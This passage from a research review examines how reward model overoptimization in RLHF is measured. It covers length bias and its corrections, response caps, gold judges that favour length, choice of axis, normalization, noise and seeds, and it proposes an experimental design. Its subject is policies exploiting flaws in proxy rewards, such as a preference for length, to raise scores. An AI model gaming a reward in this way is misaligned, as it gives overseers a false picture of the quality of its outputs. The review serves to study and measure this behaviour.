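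People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. These figures imply that the ordinary model chose the longer answer in about 78% of pairs and the quality output in about 73%. A likely reason is that *ODIN* measures correlation across answers to many prompts, while the two answers in each pair respond to the same prompt. A model could give lower scores to answers on prompts that call for long answers and still prefer the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

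Lamparth and colleagues found a similar gap in another published correction, which subtracts a smooth fit of reward against length. On AlpacaEval prompts, it reduced the average correlation between reward and length across prompts from 0.32 to 0.04 in absolute value. But within prompts, all four of the newer reward models they tested favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them this preference was stronger than the original length preference, whichever direction that had been. On GSM8K, all five reward models favoured longer answers after the correction.

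Best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, so only the correlation within prompts affects which answer it selects. With this correction, the length-controlled win rate of the selected answers fell for two of the reward models and rose for two. The method from *One Bias After Another*, which removes a length direction from the reward model's internal features, brought the correlation within prompts closer to zero for all five and improved the win rate for four. These comparisons show changes in how high gold reward is, not in where it peaks.

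*ODIN*'s results are also hard to read as overoptimization curves. The researchers trained many policies from Vicuna-7B, whose answers averaged 220 tokens, and plotted each policy's score from GPT-4 against its average answer length. They compared the best score each method achieved at each length. *ODIN* did better than an ordinary proxy with a length penalty, and eight student raters agreed when they compared policies whose answers were similar in length. This is a fair way to compare methods when the judge favours length, but it combines the best checkpoints from many runs, with at most three from each, so it would not show a rise and fall within one run.

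Singhal and colleagues balanced the proxy's training data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT, this removed the correlation between length and proxy reward, but the proxy was then barely better than chance. Balancing worked best on Stack, where the policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, down from the starting policy's 203, and won 57% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed.

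Huang, Xia and colleagues instead used the policy's internal states to keep updating the proxy during training. For Llama-3-8B trained with GRPO, this raised the length-controlled win rate from 29.5% to 35.6% and shortened answers from 2,216 to 2,011 characters. These figures are also for finished policies.

### Response caps

A cap on response length limits how far the policy can exploit length, but it may also cut off good answers. No experiment appears to have varied the cap alone and plotted the overoptimization curve for each value.

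The nearest evidence comes from reasoning models trained with a correctness check. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that a smaller token budget during training barely changes performance and makes answers only slightly shorter. In *DLER* (2025), answers that ran over the limit earned no reward. The policy quickly learned to write less, then gradually lengthened its answers until they used the whole budget. When prompts on which all rollouts succeeded or all failed were kept in training, answers levelled off at about 2,000 tokens under a 4,000-token cap. The cap alone therefore doesn't determine length. A correctness check also doesn't reward length itself, so a learned proxy could push answers toward the cap much more strongly.

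Policies can improve a lot under a tight length cap. Huang, Xia and colleagues limited summaries to 50 tokens, and all four standard algorithms raised the win rate from 42% to about 75%. Singhal and colleagues tried a softer limit, replacing overlong answers with others from the same batch before each update. On WebGPT, answers averaged 127 tokens instead of 230, and the policy won 48% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. On the other two tasks, training did not raise the reward.

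A higher length cap also gives an answer more chances to depart from the proxy's training data. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, flagged answers containing any token that a model of the proxy's training answers would not have produced at that point. The proxy agreed with the gold judge on 75.9% of comparisons involving unflagged answers and 58.1% of those involving flagged ones. If each token had a 0.1% chance of triggering a flag, about 5% of 50-token answers would be flagged, compared with 39% of 500-token answers. The flagged answers in the experiment may also have been longer, so length itself could account for some of the drop in agreement.

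Because of these effects, leaving the length cap unreported is a serious omission. For the founding study, the plausible caps are 256 and 1,000 tokens. At 0.02 nats per token, answers that filled the cap would have a KL divergence of about 5 nats with the smaller cap and 20 with the larger. The best-of-n axis would be the same under either cap, but a cap of 256 would change which answers were available to select.

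The story-writing runs by Raychev and colleagues have two recorded length caps, 1,500 and 2,048 tokens. If stories grew until they hit the cap, the gold judge would have rated unfinished stories, and missing endings could explain part of the late fall in gold rating. The training code also excluded the last token of each story, which is normally the one that ends it, so the updates never acted directly on the decision to stop. Reporting the average length and the share of truncated stories at each checkpoint would show whether the cap mattered.

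### Gold judges that favour length

If the gold judge also favours length, that preference can delay the measured peak or hide it. In the earlier hypothetical curve, the true gold reward is d(0.8 − 0.2d) and peaks at 4 nats, or n ≈ 147. If answers get longer in proportion to d and the judge adds a bonus of 0.2d for the extra length, the measured curve becomes d(1 − 0.2d), which peaks at 6.25 nats, or n ≈ 1,400. With a bonus of 0.6d, the peak moves to about 12 nats, which takes more than 500,000 samples, so a study that stopped at 60,000 would show no overoptimization.

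A cap can itself create a peak in this situation. Suppose that, with the smaller bonus, answers reach the cap at d = 2.2. The bonus stops growing there and no longer offsets the underlying decline, so the measured curve peaks at that point. Raising the cap would move the peak without changing the proxy or the true quality of the answers.

The bias is common among the judges researchers use. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) summarizes evidence that GPT-4 prefers longer answers as a judge, and that correcting 33 reward models for length improved their average score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, by 3.11 points. It also reports that length control raised AlpacaEval's agreement with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

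In the standard set-up, the gold judge also labels the proxy's training data, so the proxy learns the judge's preference for length. That preference can then appear as overoptimization only to the extent that the two models differ in how strongly they favour length.

Researchers could check for this without further training by scoring the saved answers from one run with both a raw and a length-controlled judge, then comparing when the two scores peak. If the length-controlled score peaked earlier, the raw judge's preference for longer answers had masked part of the decline.

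## Checks on measurement: when a shifted peak is real

A gold judge that favours long answers can move a peak without any change in the answers' true quality. So can the choice of horizontal axis, the way researchers normalize the scores, random noise and a limited range of data. Each can also hide a real shift.

### Four horizontal axes

Researchers plot gold reward against n, KL divergence, training steps or proxy reward. If two policies peak at the same place, what that means depends on which of these is on the x-axis.

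| Axis | Meaning of a shared peak | When the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| n | Both policies need the same number of samples | Outside best-of-n |
| KL divergence | Both peak equally far from their own starting points | Different optimizers, answer lengths or temperatures |
| Training steps | The same training recipe should stop at the same time | Different learning rates or batch sizes |
| Proxy reward | The proxy stops helping at the same score | Different proxies, or one proxy rescaled for each policy |

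For best-of-n, the first two axes always put policies in the same order, because researchers calculate KL from n. The calculated value is only an upper bound on the true KL, and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) treats it as one. n is therefore the safer label when answers often repeat.

The optimizer affects KL so strongly that it can hide any effect of the policy. Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL than best-of-n, so comparing one policy's best-of-n curve with another policy's PPO curve on a KL axis would show a large shift caused by the optimizer. The two methods look much more alike on a plot of gold reward against proxy reward.

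The choice of x-axis can matter even when all the runs use PPO. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, runs with and without a KL penalty had the same gold reward at the same KL, but the penalized runs had a higher proxy reward. Plotting gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL would therefore make the penalized runs appear to peak at a higher score, even if the peak hadn't moved in KL.

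Comparing the peak's position in both KL and proxy reward can help explain a shift. If the peak moves in KL but not in proxy reward, as in the earlier toy model, the proxy still fails at the same score. If it moves in both, the policies are probably reaching the same proxy score with different kinds of answers.

### What normalization hides

Gao and colleagues shifted every reward model's scores to give the starting policy an average of zero, and divided the gold scores by their standard deviation. This makes it possible to compare proxies on one policy, but it removes information needed to compare policies, as two hypothetical ones show:

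| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average gold reward at the start | 0 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of gold reward | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gold reward at the peak | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Gain | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Gain in the policy's own standard deviations | 0.8 | 0.8 |

B has higher raw scores than A. Shifting both curves to start at zero hides B's better start and shows that it gains less. Dividing by the spread then hides B's lack of variety and makes the two curves look identical.

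Neither step moves the peak on a KL axis, because shifting or stretching a curve vertically leaves its highest point in the same place. Normalizing the proxy reward does move the peak on a proxy axis. In the toy model, the peaks are at:

| Starting policy | Raw proxy reward | After subtracting the policy's mean | After also dividing by its standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2 | 2 | 2 |
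| Higher start | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Narrower | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Higher and narrower | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The last column equals √(2 · KL), so fully standardizing the proxy reward just recreates the KL axis.

Aouad and colleagues divide gold reward by a fixed standard deviation and each proxy's reward by that proxy's standard deviation over the whole pool. This is harmless because they use only one policy. If they added a second, they could keep the gold scale but would need to use the same scale for each proxy across both policies. Publishing the raw mean and standard deviation of each starting policy's gold and proxy rewards would let readers undo any normalization.

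Averages can also hide differences in the tails. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared the full distributions of proxy and gold reward, using a distance called maximum mean discrepancy. When they restarted the policy each round and kept all the preference data, the gap between average proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round. But the distance between the distributions rose at high KL in every round.

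### How flat the top is

Under the best-of-n formula R = d(α − βd), a policy at x times the peak's d has a gold reward of

1 − (1 − x)²

as a fraction of the maximum. Gold reward therefore stays within 4% of its maximum for x between 0.8 and 1.2. KL is the square of d, so this range runs from 0.64 to 1.44 times the peak KL. For a peak at 4 nats, that is 2.56 to 5.76 nats, or about 34 to 860 samples. The reinforcement learning formula gives a fraction of x(1 − log x), which is flatter still. It stays within 4% from 0.53 to 1.68 times the peak KL.

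A finding that two policies peak at the same point is weak without error bars. One policy could peak at 147 samples and another at 860, and a noisy experiment might not detect the difference. The difference might not matter much in practice either, since stopping the second policy at 147 samples would lose less than 3% of its maximum gain.

Noise makes the highest recorded point an unreliable estimate of where the true peak is. The 4-billion-parameter policy of Raychev and colleagues fell from 577 to 501 over ten steps. During those steps, a policy trained with an off-the-shelf version of the same judge rose from 414 to 542 and overtook it.

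Their error bars for peak height are wide too. They compared thinking and answer-only judges in eight settings, and the 95% interval for the difference in peak gold rating included zero in three of them. In the setting with the largest policy, the interval ran from 158 to 573 points. They calculated these intervals by resampling the recorded comparisons between stories, so the intervals leave out variation between training runs.

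### Too few seeds

Studies commonly use three random seeds, according to Wolf and colleagues. If the peak's location varies between runs with a standard deviation of 30%, the peaks of two policies with three seeds each would have to be about 49% apart to differ by two standard errors. With eight seeds each, a 30% gap would be enough.

Wolf's team grouped results from all seeds by KL and averaged the gold reward within each group, which can create a peak that no run had. If one run climbs steadily to a gold reward of 1 and ends at 100 nats, while another stays at 0.4 all the way to 200 nats, the average reaches 0.7 at 100 nats and then drops to 0.4 because only the worse run is left. Plotting each seed separately, or marking where runs end, would reveal the problem.

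### Pools that end too early

A pool can show a downturn only if it extends well past the peak. The table gives the latest best-of-n peak that would be followed by a 4% fall before the pool runs out, assuming the best-of-n formula holds.

| Answers per prompt | Largest KL (nats) | Latest peak with a 4% fall after it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | n ≈ 9 |
| 32 | 2.5 | n ≈ 14 |
| 128 | 3.9 | n ≈ 39 |
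| 1,024 | 5.9 | n ≈ 166 |
| 8,192 | 8.0 | n ≈ 700 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | n ≈ 2,800 |

These limits are generous because a pool's estimates are least certain at its largest n. The pools of 32 answers that Frick and colleagues published are therefore too small to show most of the peaks discussed so far.

Aouad and colleagues record the peak as the highest average gain at any n up to 8,192. If gold reward is still rising at n = 8,192, the recorded peak is too low and the true peak lies at an unknown larger n. This is most likely to happen with the best proxies. A study comparing policies should report such a peak as "beyond 8,192".

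### Fits that go beyond the data

It is risky to calculate a peak by fitting a formula to a short curve. The hypothetical curve from earlier, with α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, peaks at n ≈ 147. If the formula is fitted to gold rewards measured only at n = 4 and n = 32, errors of 0.02 in opposite directions move the calculated peak to either 55 or 980.

The best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues correctly predicted gold reward in an advance test. But their formulas underestimated proxy reward when extended to higher KL, and they never found a satisfactory formula for it. This makes γ less reliable as a measure of overoptimization, because Kim and colleagues calculate it from fitted curves for both rewards. Two policies could have different γ values because the formula fits one policy's proxy curve better than the other's.

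### Gold judges that resemble the proxy

A gold judge that shares the proxy's mistakes can hide a peak. This was a concern for Raychev and colleagues, whose gold judge came from the same model family as the proxies and had labeled the proxies' training data.

They checked the result with a second judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had not labeled any of the data. For policies trained with answer-only and thinking judges, the team took the checkpoint with the highest gold rating. The second judge then compared the two checkpoints' stories on 40 randomly chosen prompts in each of two settings:

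| Size of the proxy judge | Answer-only lead under the gold judge (Elo) | Win rate implied by that lead | Win rate under the second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 135 | 69% | 17 of 40 (42%) |
| 14B | 269 | 82% | 25 of 40 (62%) |

The gold ratings imply that the answer-only side should win about 60 of the 80 comparisons (75%). With the second judge, it won 42 (52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%). This result is compatible with no advantage and hard to reconcile with one as large as the gold ratings imply.

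One possible reason is shared mistakes. Another is that the team picked each policy's checkpoint by gold rating, which favours checkpoints that the gold judge happened to overrate. The second judge also had different instructions, including one not to favour length, and saw each pair in only one order. As another Qwen3 model, it may share some of the gold judge's mistakes.

Raychev and colleagues suggest that judges revert to the preferences of their original models when scoring unfamiliar stories. They propose comparing the gold judge with the model it was trained from on human stories, stories from early in the policy's training and stories from late in it. If the two models' preferences matched increasingly on later stories, that would support the idea, though it wouldn't show that the stories had got worse.

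When a proxy agrees closely with the gold judge, it is hard to tell whether the proxy is good or just resembles the judge. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, sampled 128 answers per prompt from a Mistral 7B model and used the reward model Eurus-RM-7B as the gold judge. On three sets of prompts, the scores of one proxy, RM-Mistral-7B, had rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.75 with the gold scores, while four other proxies had correlations of 0.09 to 0.50. RM-Mistral-7B and the gold judge both descend from Mistral 7B, which may explain their agreement. But the other four proxies are also much smaller, so RM-Mistral-7B may agree more because it is a better reward model.

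A reward model used as the gold judge may also approximate correctness better on one policy's answers than on another's, which could make the policies' measured peaks differ. Kim and colleagues calculated γ with a strong reward model as the gold judge and again with correctness, and measured how much of the variation in γ each of their 16 test sets explained. Changing the gold judge altered this share by less than one percentage point for every test set on Llama's answers, but by up to 11 points on MetaMATH-Mistral's.

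Using different model families for the gold judge and the proxies solves only part of the problem. Aouad and colleagues paired a Llama-based gold judge with Qwen3 proxies, but the gold judge still labeled the proxies' training data. That is unavoidable when the judge stands in for people, so the best check is a second judge that labeled none of that data.

### A test design

A study could settle much of this by crossing four choices: two base models from different families, short and long supervised fine-tuning, sampling temperatures of 0.6 and 1, and response caps of 256 and 1,024 tokens. Only eight of the 16 resulting starting policies need new samples, because cutting a long answer off at 256 tokens gives exactly what the policy would have produced under the smaller cap.

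Each of the 16 policies would also write training answers to a common set of prompts, and the gold judge would label the same number of pairs for each. The researchers would train 17 proxies, one on each policy's answers and one on an equal mixture of all of them. They would score each policy's test pool with three proxies: its own, the one from the matching policy with the other base model, and the mixture. This would give 48 best-of-n curves.

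The number of prompts needed depends on how small a shift the study must detect. By the best-of-n formula, the first policy's gold reward is equal at 0.64 and 1.44 times its peak KL. A second policy that peaks later will have higher gold reward at the second of these points than at the first. The table assumes that both policies gain 0.8 standard deviations of gold reward at the peak, and that the quantity being compared has a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts. The 0.5 is a guess that a pilot study should replace. The prompt counts in the table give an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% significance level.

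| Increase in peak KL | Difference in gold reward between the two points | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.060 | 540 |
| 50% | 0.096 | 210 |
| 100% | 0.133 | 110 |

Sampling 8,192 answers to each of 210 prompts from each of the eight policies would produce 13.8 million answers, about 13 times as many as in the test by Aouad and colleagues. A smaller first stage with two base models, two temperatures and 128 prompts would take 4.2 million answers and could detect a doubling of the peak KL.

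The study would also need some training runs, because a mismatched proxy may do more harm in training than in best-of-n. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports PPO runs with 17 reward models on the policy Tulu 3 8B SFT. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, or had learned from different prompts than those used in PPO. In those cases, a good benchmark score often didn't help. In best-of-16, by contrast, the benchmark scores of 113 reward models had a correlation of 0.87 with performance. Best-of-16 covers only 1.8 nats of KL divergence, so mismatch might matter more at larger n. The PPO scores are also from each run's best checkpoint, so they show that mismatch lowers the peak but not whether it shifts the peak.

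Four of the starting policies, covering both base models and both lengths of fine-tuning, would be enough for this part. Training each policy against its own proxy and against the mixture, with eight seeds for each, would take 64 runs, or about 830 GPU-hours at the scale used by Wolf and colleagues. The results should list each checkpoint's training step, KL per answer and per token, raw proxy and gold rewards, average answer length and share of truncated answers.

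A second judge from a third model family should rescore the answers, and people should compare samples from just before and just after each peak. About 400 human comparisons would give a margin of error of five percentage points, compared with about 11 points in the audit by Raychev and colleagues.

The researchers should calculate an interval for the difference between two peaks by resampling prompts and, for training runs, seeds as well. If the interval excludes zero with each policy's own proxy and with the mixture, and the second judge gives the same result, the starting policy has moved the peak. A shift that appears only with another policy's proxy would suggest that the proxy's training data caused it. If the peaks occur at different KL values but at the same raw proxy reward under the mixture, the policies differ in how much KL they need to reach the score at which the proxy fails.
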